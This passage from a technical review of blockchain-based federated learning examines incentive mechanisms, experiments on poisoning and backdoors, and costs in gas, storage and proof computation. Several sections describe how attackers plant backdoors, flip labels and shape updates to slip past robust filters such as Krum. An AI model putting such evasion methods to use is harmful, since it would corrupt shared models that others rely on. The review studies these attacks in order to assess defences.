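2. Each client labels the images in a public test set, stores the labels off chain and commits to them by putting a hash on the ledger. The hash covers the file's address and a secret random number, so nobody can guess the contents.
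3. Once enough clients have committed, an outside source of verifiable random numbers pairs them up.
4. The paired clients reveal their addresses and secret numbers, and the contract checks them against the hashes.
5. The contract picks images at random, compares the labels and pays.

Committing first prevents a client from waiting to see the other answers and copying them. To avoid rewarding agreement by habit or chance, the contract subtracts a penalty. In the simplest form,

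pay = (1 if both give the same label to the same image) − (1 if their labels for two different images match)

Suppose there are ten equally common digits and each honest client labels 90% of images correctly, with mistakes spread evenly and independently. Two honest clients agree about 81% of the time on the same image and 10% of the time on different images, so each earns the difference, about 0.71 on average. If both always answer "7", they agree every time in both cases and earn nothing. A client that guesses at random also earns nothing on average.

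The goal is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which a client that expects the others to train and report honestly does best by doing the same. Witt and colleagues build on a scoring rule called Correlated Agreement. Researchers have proved that honest reporting under this rule earns at least as much as any other strategy, which is a slightly weaker result because other strategies can earn the same amount.

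The rule pays for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict, so the contract needs the frequency of each pair across all clients. Calculating these frequencies takes a lot of computation and access to every client's reports. The design also needs a public test set or a substitute, such as comparing the signs of the numbers in clients' updates. Witt and colleagues list obtaining the frequencies as an unsolved problem. They describe their proposal as a high-level architecture, which they didn't build, and leave open who should combine the models.

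### A simpler rule and its gaps

The follow-up, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, May 2026), shows that a client can earn full pay under the older rule by reversing its labels. Suppose one client reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other reports 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Because one client's 0s always line up with the other's 1s, the rule counts 0 and 1 as a match and pays each client 0.5, the same as if their reports had agreed.

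Their new rule pays only for identical answers, as in the formula above. The client that reverses its labels now earns −0.5, and the contract no longer needs to know the distribution of everyone's reports. The proof assumes that matching answers occur more often than chance and that every mismatch occurs less often. With two equally common labels, an error rate α among honest clients and a share λ of clients that reverse their labels, an honest client earns on average

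(1 − 2λ) · (½ − 2α(1 − α))

At a 10% error rate, that is 0.32 when nobody reverses their labels, 0.128 when 30% do, and zero when half do. If everyone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog", they all earn full pay, because no rule of this kind can detect the swap without outside information.

A more serious gap is the theory's assumption that a client that doesn't train has nothing informative to report. In federated learning, every client receives the current model, so a lazy client could label the test images with it. If that model is also 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the other clients', the lazy client earns 0.71 when paired with an honest client, the same as an honest one would. It earns 0.9 when paired with another lazy client using the same model, so clients have no financial reason to train.

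A group of false identities can agree beforehand on a list of random labels. Each member then earns 0.9 when paired with another member and nothing when paired with an honest client. By the same arithmetic, the group earns more per identity than honest clients do once it has about 44% of the identities. Witt and colleagues claim that honesty earns the most as long as fewer than half the clients deviate, but their proofs assume that each client bases its report only on its own observations.

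The version that compares the signs of updates doesn't need a test set. Witt and colleagues tried it on four language-model fine-tuning tasks over ten rounds. Honest clients earned the most, clients that sent reversed updates earned negative amounts, and those that sent random or empty updates earned about zero. But clients that sent one of their own earlier updates again still got part of the reward. Witt and colleagues conclude that a rational client has no reason to manipulate its reports, but they compare only the rewards, not the cost of training. By the inequality for deposits, resending an old update is worthwhile whenever training costs more than the lost pay.

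The scoring rule has a proof-of-concept contract, but the rest of the on-chain system is still a draft, with no settled way to combine models and no test against false identities.

### When everyone gets the same model

Some clients want the model itself and need no payment, but standard federated learning can still give them little reason to contribute. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) analyses clients who value accuracy and bear a fixed cost for each example they collect. A client working alone collects examples until another one would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

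If everyone receives a model trained on all the data, only the client with the lowest cost collects data, and it collects as much as it would have alone. The others already benefit from as much data as they would pay to collect. If the problem is too expensive for any client to work on alone, nobody collects data.

Their remedy adjusts the accuracy of the model each client gets. A client that contributes no more data than it would have collected alone gets a model trained on its own data. Beyond that point, the client gains slightly more from the added accuracy than it spends on each extra example, until it qualifies for the full model.

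In their example, training on m data points gives an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√m, and each data point costs 0.001. A client working alone collects 100. Ten such clients under the standard rule still collect 100 in total. Under the adjusted rule, each contributes about 260, for a total of 2,600, and accuracy rises from 0.75 to about 0.91. The threat of a worse model is enough to make the clients contribute, so all of them receive the full model. The extra accuracy only covers the cost of the extra data, so the clients are no better off than if they had worked alone, and the benefit goes to the people who use the model.

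The theorem relies on strong assumptions: all examples are equally useful, clients' costs are known or verifiable, the server follows the rules, and nobody submits fake data. An appendix relaxes the assumption about costs. A ledger could help hold the server to the rules, but it may also prevent the server from giving worse models to clients that contribute less. Biscotti publishes every full model, and so does BlockFL in effect, so neither can vary the model by client.

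### Competitors with a reason to lie

Companies that train a model together may also gain from damaging each other's copies. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that each hold some samples and want an accurate estimate of an average for themselves and inaccurate estimates for their rivals. A client can add noise to the number it reports and remove the effect of that noise from the result it gets back, so only its rivals' estimates get worse. Without a penalty, some client always gains by adding more noise, so there is no stable outcome with a limited amount of it.

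Dorner and colleagues charge each client in proportion to the squared distance between its report mᵢ and the average report m̄, then give the money to the others:

penalty for i = C · |mᵢ − m̄|² − the average of C · |mⱼ − m̄|² over the other clients j

They prove that honesty by all N clients is an equilibrium if C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1). With ten clients, adding noise with a variance of 1 raises each rival's squared error by 1/100, but the client that adds it pays an extra 80/100 · C on average, so it loses more than it gains if C exceeds 1/80. If all clients are honest, the expected payments cancel out.

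Other equilibria exist, though Dorner and colleagues consider them hard to coordinate on. They also assume that clients value money and model quality on the same scale and have no outside knowledge of the true average. The payments cancel only because all clients come from the same population. A client whose data differed from the others' in every round would keep paying even if it were honest. A client that sent something close to the expected average without collecting any data would pay very little, because the rule penalizes distortion and doesn't measure effort.

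For training over many rounds, their theorem limits how much noise a rational client adds. It covers only noise that clients plan in advance, and it requires an error function with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. Clients could run the payments without a server if they sent their reports publicly and could commit to paying. Deposits in a smart contract would provide that commitment, but then everyone could read the updates.

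A version without payments sends noisier results back to clients whose reports look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later corrected its theorem to require that every client rely at least a little on the shared result. A language model's attempt to formalise the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, had revealed that this assumption was missing. A client that ignores the shared result isn't harmed by noise in it, so it could sabotage the others without being penalised.

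### Recent work on differing clients

Later papers study clients whose data or interests differ. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) constructs pairs of nearly identical situations and shows that a client would gain by misreporting its data distribution in one or the other. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) looks for incentives that make clients report truthfully while training still converges. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) looks for a similar guarantee when clients choose how much to take part.

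*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) scores the data each client submits and uses the score to decide how much of the others' data that client receives. The paper proves that clients do best by submitting their data truthfully and lose nothing by taking part. The proof assumes that no client holds as much data as all the others combined. The mechanism also collects clients' datasets and gives parts of them to other clients. Hospitals and banks turned to federated learning to avoid sharing data this way.

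## Prototype experiments under attack

The proofs about filters and payments depend on assumptions that most prototypes don't meet. Experiments can show how these prototypes behave under the attacks that researchers try. Most experiments on blockchain designs use small models and attackers that follow a fixed script. In these tests, the choice of filter matters much more than whether there is a ledger.

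### Label flipping in Biscotti

Shayan and colleagues ran Biscotti with 100 peers on 20 cloud machines in six regions and trained two small models for 100 rounds. One model, with 7,850 parameters, recognised MNIST's handwritten digits. The other, with 25 parameters, predicted whether credit-card customers would miss their next payment. Each peer had an equal share of the data, either 600 digits or 210 customers.

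In Biscotti's attack experiment, 30 of the 100 peers trained on false labels. In the digit dataset, they labelled every 1 as a 7, and in the credit dataset, they labelled every customer who defaulted as one who paid. Plain federated learning had difficulty converging with these attackers present. Under the same attack, Biscotti ended with about the same error on both datasets as federated learning without attackers.

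With the default committee of three verifiers, Biscotti took more rounds to reach that result. Attackers often held two of the three seats and approved one another's updates, so the attack rate (the share of targeted examples that the model gets wrong) fluctuated before it settled. Training recovered because the honest peers' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87%. By the formula for captured committees, this cuts the chance of a dishonest majority from about 22% per round to under 5%.

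The attackers still finished with 13% of the total stake. If they had earned nothing, their 300 starting units would have shrunk to 1.4% after 100 rounds of full payouts, so they collected about an eighth of the new stake, or roughly five of the 41 payments in an average round. Some of those payments were for committee work, and the rest must have been for updates that got through. The recovery also depended on the filter catching most of the false labels.

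Shayan and colleagues repeated the digit test with committees of 26 and 200 peers. Biscotti needed no more rounds than federated learning without attackers, and the attack rate stayed below 24.9% after the first five rounds. That is a loose upper limit. About a tenth of the digits are 1s, so a model that misread a quarter of them would lose only about 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

The set-up made filtering easier in two ways. The experiments split the data evenly, which is the best case for Multi-Krum. And when Shayan and colleagues worked out how many updates a verifier should see, they had the verifiers wait for every peer and then draw the same random sample. This kept fast attackers from crowding the sample, which they could do in normal operation.

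### Noise and unmasking

Biscotti's Multi-Krum filter fails to stop poisoning when the masking noise is too strong. With 30 attackers among 100 peers, it worked when ε was 2 or more and failed when ε was 1 or less. Biscotti's default of 2 is therefore close to the point of failure, and halving ε for stronger privacy would disable this defence.

Shayan and colleagues calculated the probability of an attack in which a peer's noisers and a verifier collude to unmask its update, but they didn't stage the attack. They report that attackers need at least 15% of the stake when each peer has three noisers and more than 30% when it has five. With ten noisers, they report no violations even if attackers hold half the stake.

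These thresholds look like the points where the probability becomes visible on a graph. With 15% of the stake and three noisers, attackers supply all the noise about 0.3% of the time and hold at least one of three verifier seats 39% of the time. They would unmask roughly one update in 800, or about ten of the 8,000 or so that honest peers send in 100 rounds. The graph also omits Biscotti's default of two noisers. With that setting, attackers holding 30% of the stake would unmask about 6% of the honest updates each round.

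Shayan and colleagues staged the attacks on summed updates that produced the recognisable zero and the blurred face. They also ran them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Single examples became harder to make out as the number of updates in a sum grew, though they judged this by looking at the pictures. They didn't test whether an attacker could tell that a particular person's record was in the training data.

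### Pools that compete on a ledger

Later prototypes face a wider range of attacks. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds on a consensus method called Proof of Federated Learning, which divides the clients into separate pools. Each pool has a miner that combines its clients' updates into a candidate model. The network tests the candidates on public validation data and puts the best one on the ledger. A poisoned update can spoil only its own pool's candidate, which the network then does not select. *Resilient Federated Chain* lets each miner use a robust rule such as Krum instead of the plain average.

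The experiments trained image classifiers on four datasets for 100 rounds, with 75 clients per round. Attackers flipped labels and scaled up their updates to overwhelm the average. They were in a single pool in one scenario and in every pool in another. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | No attack | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, ordinary server | 97% | 10% | 10% |
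| Plain average, pools on a ledger | 96% | 96% | 16% |
| Krum, ordinary server | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Krum, pools on a ledger | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Pooling worked very well against attackers confined to one pool but failed when they were in every pool. Krum resisted the attacks in every case, with or without a ledger, but it lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points when there was no attack.

An ordinary server has no pools, so its last two columns are two runs of the same test, and such runs can differ widely. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, plain averaging on a server finished with 11% accuracy in one run and 98% in the other. García-Márquez and colleagues give no error margins. They conclude that their design beats the same filters without a ledger, but the differences they found, usually a few points, are too small to support this.

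The test with attackers in every pool was also milder than it sounds, because García-Márquez and colleagues made sure that at least one pool always had few enough attackers for its filter to work. They don't report what share of clients were attackers.

García-Márquez and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a white square in the corner of an image meant to make the model answer with a label the attacker chose. With attackers in every pool, the version with Krum on a ledger scored 78% on the attacker's task for EMNIST, compared with 98% for the plain average. They nevertheless call the attack a failure because the model's loss on that task was very high. They take this to mean the model gave the attacker's answer with little confidence, so a confidence threshold would screen it out.

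The reported loss doesn't support this. The loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired label. When that label is the model's first choice among ten, its probability is at least 1/10, so the loss is at most 2.3. The average loss was about 12, so nearly all of it must have come from the 22% of cases in which the backdoor failed. Very little can be inferred from that average about the model's confidence in the other 78%. García-Márquez and colleagues also don't report how an unattacked model would score on the same task, so it's hard to tell how much of the 78% is due to the backdoor.

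### Filters in a smart contract, and an audit trail

Akram and colleagues, whose smart contract runs inside trusted hardware, tested three aggregation rules: Krum, the median, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. They divided 2,126 patients' records for predicting irregular heartbeats among 10 clients, up to 3 of them malicious. They also used MNIST with 15 clients, up to 5 of them malicious. The clients had different mixtures of data.

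The experiments included four attacks, three of them more sophisticated than label flipping. In one of these three, attackers copied an honest client, as in the mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues. In the other two, they sent altered versions of the honest clients' average. The simulated attackers could see the honest updates, which the real contract would hide, so in that respect the test was harsher than real use would be.

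Label flipping did little harm. Krum performed best when attackers sent a distorted average. Mimicry was the hardest attack to resist on MNIST, and the trimmed mean did worst against it, although accuracy on the medical data reached about 90%. The results resembled those of SABLE, a system that computes the trimmed mean on encrypted updates without a ledger. The ledger restricted the choice of defence. Akram and colleagues considered rules that limit the length of an update, but these take so much computation that the network might have rejected the transactions.

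Chowdhury and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of training with and without a blockchain. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 50 clients that held uneven mixtures of digits, and they made 10%, 20% or 30% of the clients malicious. The attackers either reversed their updates or planted an error involving the digit 0. The researchers tested the plain average, the median and Krum, each with no audit trail, with an ordinary log and with a blockchain, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Under strong attack, the model collapsed with the plain average but kept learning with the median and Krum. Adding a log or a blockchain made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the attackers' success rate. The researchers had expected this because an audit takes place after training.

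Chowdhury and colleagues credit the blockchain with better accountability. With 30% attackers, they report that auditors could identify 95% of the attackers from the blockchain and 65% from the log, and that "tamper detection" was 92% against 58%. These differences are hard to interpret because both records show which client sent which update, and with either one an auditor must examine the update to decide whether it was malicious. Signatures identify the sender but don't make that judgement easier. The researchers also define tamper detection as the share of malicious updates that the auditor catches, which has nothing to do with whether anyone altered the record. They don't report how often an auditor would accuse an honest client, which could happen often with uneven data.

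### Separating the ledger from the filter

Krum gives the same answer for the same updates whether a server or a smart contract runs it, apart from rounding, and experiments that make a fair comparison are consistent with this. Shayan and colleagues instead compared Biscotti, which uses Multi-Krum, with federated learning that had no filter. A trusted server running Multi-Krum would have been a fairer baseline. It would probably have beaten the version of Biscotti with a three-member committee, because it would have had no committee for attackers to join and no need for noise to hide the updates from verifiers.

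Pooling is the only case where a ledger-based system clearly beat an ordinary server using the same averaging rule. But the improvement came from dividing the clients into groups and testing each group's model on validation data, which a server could also do.

These experiments mostly don't test a dishonest coordinator, the party that combines the updates and that a ledger is meant to constrain. Biscotti's test did include dishonest verifiers, and the swings in the three-member run show how much damage they can do. But no experiment simulated a coordinator that drops a client, forges a total or rewrites its log, so the poisoning results don't show how well a ledger protects against one.

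### Attacks designed to pass the filter

It also matters whether the attackers took the defence into account. Shayan and colleagues' attackers did not adapt to it. García-Márquez and colleagues assume that attackers know which filter each pool uses, but the attacks they ran did not use that knowledge.

Researchers had found ways around robust aggregation before most of these systems existed. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that clients could plant a backdoor in a shared model. A year later, *A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, described an attack in which all the attackers shift their updates by the same small amount. Each poisoned update falls within the normal spread of the honest ones, so the filter has no outlier to remove, but the shifts add up over many rounds. The more the honest clients differ, the larger these shifts can be. Biscotti's noise probably allows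 even larger shifts, since its verifiers compare masked updates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Later attacks calculate the most damaging update that a filter is still likely to accept. Some require the attacker to know the aggregation rule, and some assume that the attacker can see every client's data. In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues compared their own filter with six other defences under six attacks, including label flipping, small coordinated shifts, mimicry and three optimised attacks of this kind. Between 10% and 40% of the 20 or 30 clients were malicious. The tasks were recognising handwritten characters, judging the sentiment of tweets and classifying artificial data. The table shows the average accuracy each defence lost, in percentage points, compared with plain averaging without an attack.

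| Defence | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, their earlier filter | 1.8 |
| Their new filter, designed for zero-knowledge proofs | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum | 4.1 |
| Lomar | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 |

All of these ran on an ordinary server. The old, simple rules did well, though Krum was told the true number of attackers. The three at the bottom try to detect malicious clients, and their results were much more uneven than their averages suggest. SafeFL did well against label flipping on the handwritten characters, but its accuracy fell to between 7% and 15% under small coordinated shifts, mimicry and one of the optimised attacks, compared with 83% without an attack. Success against label flipping, the only poisoning attack in Biscotti's tests, is therefore weak evidence of success against other attacks.

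The new filter found every attacker in five of the six attacks. In the sixth, an optimised attack called Min-sum, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were. None of the attacks was designed against this filter, so an attacker who studied it might do better. The comparison also measures overall accuracy, which a backdoor is meant to leave intact, so that measure could miss a successful backdoor.

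*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies compromised devices that don't communicate with one another and know nothing about the server's defence. Each device uses only its own data and the shared models it has received. On six datasets, the attack got past eight defences, five of them robust aggregation rules, and did more damage than six earlier attacks. Hiding the updates, as Biscotti does, wouldn't stop this attack because it doesn't use other devices' updates. A ledger that stores every model also gives a newcomer the full training history that the attack relies on.

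Mouri and colleagues found that a server can reduce the damage if it holds a small, trusted dataset to compare updates with, but they object that in federated learning the server shouldn't hold any client data. Designs that score models on public data, such as the competing pools, avoid this objection but share Blade-FL's weakness that clients can adapt to the test.

### How many attackers to expect

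Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that the research literature often exaggerates the danger of attacks. Many experiments put a fixed number of attackers into every round, whereas a real server picks clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four in a given round. When Chen and colleagues re-ran published attacks on image, text and tabular data under more realistic conditions, the results varied a lot between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks that had looked strong lost their effect or damaged the model enough for an operator to notice.

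Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *BackFed* that inconsistent set-ups, programming errors and unrealistic assumptions make published results on backdoors hard to compare. When they tested attacks and defences on vision and language tasks under common conditions, both showed failures that the original papers hadn't reported.

These findings conflict with *XFED* less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks against plain averaging and limited how often attackers take part, while Mouri and colleagues tested whether defences work once enough devices are compromised. According to earlier research, that takes around 20% of devices, or 200,000 phones in a network of a million. Infecting that many is difficult, but Mouri and colleagues point out that malware spread through an app or a software update could do it.

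Random selection gives much less protection in the blockchain prototypes. In Biscotti, every peer without a committee seat trains in every round, so if 30 of 100 peers are attackers, nearly all 30 take part each time. The same is true of a small group of hospitals that all contribute to each round. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic in such a group, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded organisations. They don't discuss the possibility that a member is itself dishonest, which deposits and audit trails are meant to deal with.

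In a system that anyone can join, an attacker can register its own clients instead of infecting other people's devices. Researchers have already published attacks that use fake clients. Mouri and colleagues expect identity checks to catch many of these clients, but a permissionless ledger has no such checks.

Operators who want protection from poisoning can use a robust aggregation rule without a ledger, but few platforms offer one. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, only IBM's, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower include a rule such as Krum.

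## Measured costs in time, fees and storage

Running a filter such as Krum inside a blockchain system doesn't make it better at stopping poisoned updates, so anyone adding a ledger for its record needs to know what it requires in time, fees and storage. The published figures come from prototypes. Biscotti's extra time comes from its cryptography and from waiting for committees. AuditFL adds transaction fees, and designs with zero-knowledge proofs need minutes of computation per round.

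### Biscotti's running time

Shayan and colleagues timed Biscotti with 200 honest peers training the digit model, which has 7,850 parameters. They used large committees of 26 verifiers and 26 aggregators, and 5 noisers per trainer. Biscotti took 266.7 minutes to run 100 rounds, while ordinary federated learning took 20.8 minutes. They report this as 13.8 times longer, but the ratio of the two times is 12.8. Both systems combined 70 updates per round and reached 92% accuracy.

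That is 160 seconds per round against 12.5, so Biscotti added about 148 seconds. The ratio is so high partly because each peer takes only one training step per round, on 10 examples. If clients trained for ten minutes per round and the overhead stayed at 148 seconds, rounds would take about 25% longer, but the overhead grows with the size of the model.

Secure aggregation takes most of the time. For this model, each contributor makes about 15,700 secret shares, which the aggregators have to collect and check. Fetching noise is the fastest stage because a peer contacts only a few noisers. The time per round barely changed between 40 and 100 peers, as long as the committees stayed at their default size of three.

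Larger committees slow Biscotti down. Shayan and colleagues enlarged one committee at a time in a network of 100 peers. Extra noisers added little time. Extra aggregators added more, because contributors have to send shares to all of them and the aggregators have more partners to coordinate with. With many verifiers, blocks often ran short of approved updates, and the aggregators had to wait out the 90-second time limit. Going from 10 to 26 verifiers made little further difference because the limit is fixed. One such wait would take up more than half of an average 160-second round, so part of the slowdown from larger, safer committees is idle time. Shayan and colleagues suggest that aggregators could wait for fewer updates.

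Departing committee members can cause the same wait. In a test with 100 peers and the credit-card model, Shayan and colleagues removed one peer and added another every 15 seconds, and training still converged.

### Gas in AuditFL

AuditFL leaves training and averaging off chain, so its ledger costs mostly consist of fees. Balla and Lalis ran it with 200 clients for 12 rounds on MNIST. Accuracy was 89.21%, identical to ordinary federated learning, because both runs combined the same updates. With N clients and R rounds, the number of transactions is

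2 + R × (2N + 2) + N

Balla and Lalis counted 5,026 transactions for 200 clients and 12 rounds. Together these used 829.7 million gas, or about 345,700 gas per client per round. In each round, every client sends one transaction to reserve a ticket and another to publish an identifier, and the coordinator sends one to fund the round and another to finalise it. Each client also makes one claim at the end, and two more transactions deploy the contract and list the task.

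| Step | Total gas | Gas per client per round |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving tickets | 314.3 million | 130,960 |
| Publishing identifiers | 408.7 million | 170,290 |
| Everything else | 106.7 million | 44,460 |
| Total | 829.7 million | 345,710 |

One client's participation in one round uses as much gas as 16 plain transfers of ether, which take 21,000 gas each. A tighter contract could probably use less. The prototype writes each identifier as text, which takes about 71 bytes, while the hash itself is 32 bytes.

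Ethereum limits the gas in each block, and validators raised that limit from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. At the new limit, Balla and Lalis's run would fill almost 14 blocks, or nearly three minutes of Ethereum's entire capacity at one block every 12 seconds. A single round takes about 69 million gas, more than one block can hold. If gas per client stayed the same, a round with 10,000 clients would fill 58 blocks and use the whole network's capacity for more than 11 minutes.

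A higher gas limit would help, but not soon. Developers postponed a test of a 200 million limit in October, according to *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Glamsterdam upgrade may slip into 2027, according to *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* (Smith, 2026). It would also change how much gas some operations use, so AuditFL's total could change.

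Ethereum's limit on single transactions could also restrict the number of clients. The Block's *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* describes a cap of 16.77 million gas per transaction. AuditFL's coordinator finalises each round in a single transaction, which uses more gas as the number of clients grows. If finalising accounts for nearly all the gas in the "everything else" row, it takes about 8.9 million gas per round with 200 clients and would reach the cap at around 400. Tasks with more clients would need a contract that finalises each round in batches.

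### What the gas costs in money

In money, the run is currently cheap. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median price of 0.062 gwei per unit of gas on 26 November 2026, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and the site listed ether at $1,692. At those prices:

829.7 million × 0.062 gwei = 0.051 ether, or about $87

Each client would pay about 3.6 cents per round, or 44 cents for all 12 rounds.

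This figure will soon be out of date. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) suggests that the same run would have cost several times as much at the start of November. If gas rose to 10 gwei and ether stayed at $1,692, the run would cost about $14,000 and each client would pay almost $6 per round. Large tasks would also raise their own fees, because Ethereum increases its base fee whenever blocks are more than half full.

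Balla and Lalis ran these measurements on a local test chain called Anvil, with no other users and no network delay. The gas figures should carry over to a public network under the same gas rules. The experiment didn't test how long clients would wait for their transactions, or how many would miss a deadline because a block was full.

### Why updates stay off chain

A parameter usually takes 4 bytes, so one update to a model with a million parameters takes 4 MB. If 100 clients each send one update per round for 100 rounds, the 10,000 updates take 40 GB. Storing them on a ledger with 100 full copies would take 4 TB. The table compares this with two other choices for the same training run.

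| What the ledger keeps | Storage on every machine |
|---|---|
| Every update | 40 GB |
| One total and one full model per round, as in Biscotti | 0.8 GB |
| A 32-byte hash of every update and model | 0.32 MB |

A model with a million parameters is small. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, give the example of ResNet-50, an image model with 25 million parameters that takes up about 100 MB. With ResNet-50, the same training run would leave 1 TB of data on every machine.

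The updates wouldn't fit into the blocks either. Rangwala and colleagues put the practical limit for a public blockchain transaction at hundreds of kilobytes, so a client would have to split even a 4 MB update into many pieces. *EIP-7935* (Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues), which proposed Ethereum's 60 million gas limit, put the largest possible block at the time at 1.79 MiB, less than half the size of one such update.

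In AuditFL's run with 200 clients, off-chain storage held 2,413 files totalling 144.9 MiB, while the hashes that identify them took up 0.163 MiB on the ledger, almost 900 times less. The files average about 63 kB, which is the size of 7,850 parameters at 8 bytes each, so the model was probably as small as Biscotti's. A model with a million parameters, stored at 4 bytes each, would increase the files to nearly 10 GB without changing the size of the hashes or the gas used.

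Rangwala and colleagues report that off-chain files on networks like IPFS typically take 5 to 60 seconds to access, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for data on a ledger. A coordinator that collects a hundred large updates may therefore spend longer waiting for files than for blocks.

### What proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation to make but little to check. The measurements below come from three systems from 2025 and 2026. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), clients prove how accurate their models are on a test set, and the most accurate client writes the next block. The other two systems are *zkFL-Health*, in which the aggregator makes the proof, and Taherpour and Wang's ZK-HybridFL.

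| Source | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taherpour and Wang | 3,600 | 3.2 s (CPU), 0.51 s (GPU) | 0.02 s | error on 10 examples |
| Taherpour and Wang | 29,000 | 360 s (CPU), 44 s (GPU) | 0.11 s | error on 10 examples |
| Taherpour and Wang | 1.3 million | 665 s (CPU), 76 s (GPU) | 0.10 s | error on 10 examples |
| Fu and colleagues | about 75,000 | 195 s | 4.9 s, including votes | accuracy on a test set |
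| Fu and colleagues | about 102,000 | 168 s | 4.8 s, including votes | accuracy on a test set |
| *zkFL-Health* | 8 million | 10 min (CPU), 45 s (GPU) | under 0.01 s | part of the aggregation |
| *zkFL-Health* | 23 million | 25 min (CPU), 113 s (GPU) | under 0.01 s | part of the aggregation |

None of these proofs covers training. The proofs in the last two rows look fastest for their size because they cover the least. The proof in *zkFL-Health* covers only the accumulation steps, and the design relies on trusted hardware for the full calculation over all 8 million parameters. Anyone who doesn't trust that hardware can't take 45 seconds as the time for a complete proof.

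The number of parameters is a poor guide to proving time. Taherpour and Wang's image model has 1.3 million parameters and their language model has 29,000, yet the image model's proof took less than twice as long. By their count, the image model also needs about 300 times as many operations per example, although they write that proving time grows roughly in line with the number of operations. Their figures therefore don't support estimates for larger models.

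The image model's proving key, a file the client needs to make its proofs, takes up 31 GB. Taherpour and Wang say clients can load it into the GPU in pieces, which adds under 5% to the time, but a phone couldn't practically store it. They measured the GPU times on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that few clients own.

Fu and colleagues simulated all the nodes on a laptop. After a one-time setup of about 200 seconds, a round with 100 nodes on the CIFAR-10 photographs took 201 seconds, 97% of it spent on proving. At that rate, proofs and consensus would take about 11 hours over their 200-round training run. Doubling the number of nodes added less than 3% to the round time because clients make their proofs in parallel.

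Taherpour and Wang let clients continue training while their proofs run in the background, and a missing proof counts against a client only after two rounds. This hides the delay only if proofs take less time than rounds. They say a round for the image model takes 24 to 30 seconds, so a 76-second proof would miss the two-round grace period, although they call the period sufficient. A client with one GPU would also fall at least 46 seconds further behind in every round. Elsewhere they report rounds of 7.7 to 8.9 seconds on the same task, which would make the backlog worse. The language model's 44-second proof barely fits within its 46-second rounds.

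Taherpour and Wang understate how much of a block their checks fill. Checking one basic proof takes 19,000 to 24,000 gas on their test network, where a block holds 2 million. They write that the proofs of 30 clients fill less than 1% of a block, but the correct share is about a third. With the commitments and two additional checks, each update takes 124,000 gas, so 30 clients need 3.7 million gas, or almost two full blocks. They report this as below 5% of one block.

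Checking a proof from *zkFL-Health* took about 240,000 gas on Sepolia, a public Ethereum test network. The paper prices this at $8.50 per round and concludes that public Ethereum is viable only through add-on networks that reduce gas costs. At the November 2026 prices used above, the same check would cost about 2.5 cents, which weakens the fee argument against using Ethereum directly, at least for now.

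### Permissioned and public ledgers

*zkFL-Health* compares Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned ledger, with Ethereum. Fabric, run by three organisations, handled 850 to 1,200 transactions per second and confirmed them in under half a second. Ethereum handled 15 to 30 per second, with a delay of about 12 seconds. That delay is the interval between blocks, although the paper labels it "finality". An Ethereum block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes, and reversing it after that would cost validators a large part of their stake.

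Fabric's speed also depends on weaker protection. The three organisations used a voting method called Raft, which tolerates machines that crash but not machines that send false messages. A consortium whose members distrust one another would need a method that also tolerates dishonest (Byzantine) participants. Rangwala and colleagues note that in the classic version of such a method, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. Four machines would exchange on the order of 16 messages per decision, and 100 machines on the order of 10,000. Newer designs limit the vote to a small committee to avoid this growth.

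The number of clients determines whether throughput matters. The table uses AuditFL's 2N + 2 transactions per round for N clients and assumes that nobody else is using the ledger.

| Clients | Transactions per round | Time on Fabric | Time on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102 | about 0.1 s | 3 to 7 s |
| 200 | 402 | 0.3 to 0.5 s | 13 to 27 s |
| 1 million | 2 million | 28 to 39 min | 19 to 37 hours |

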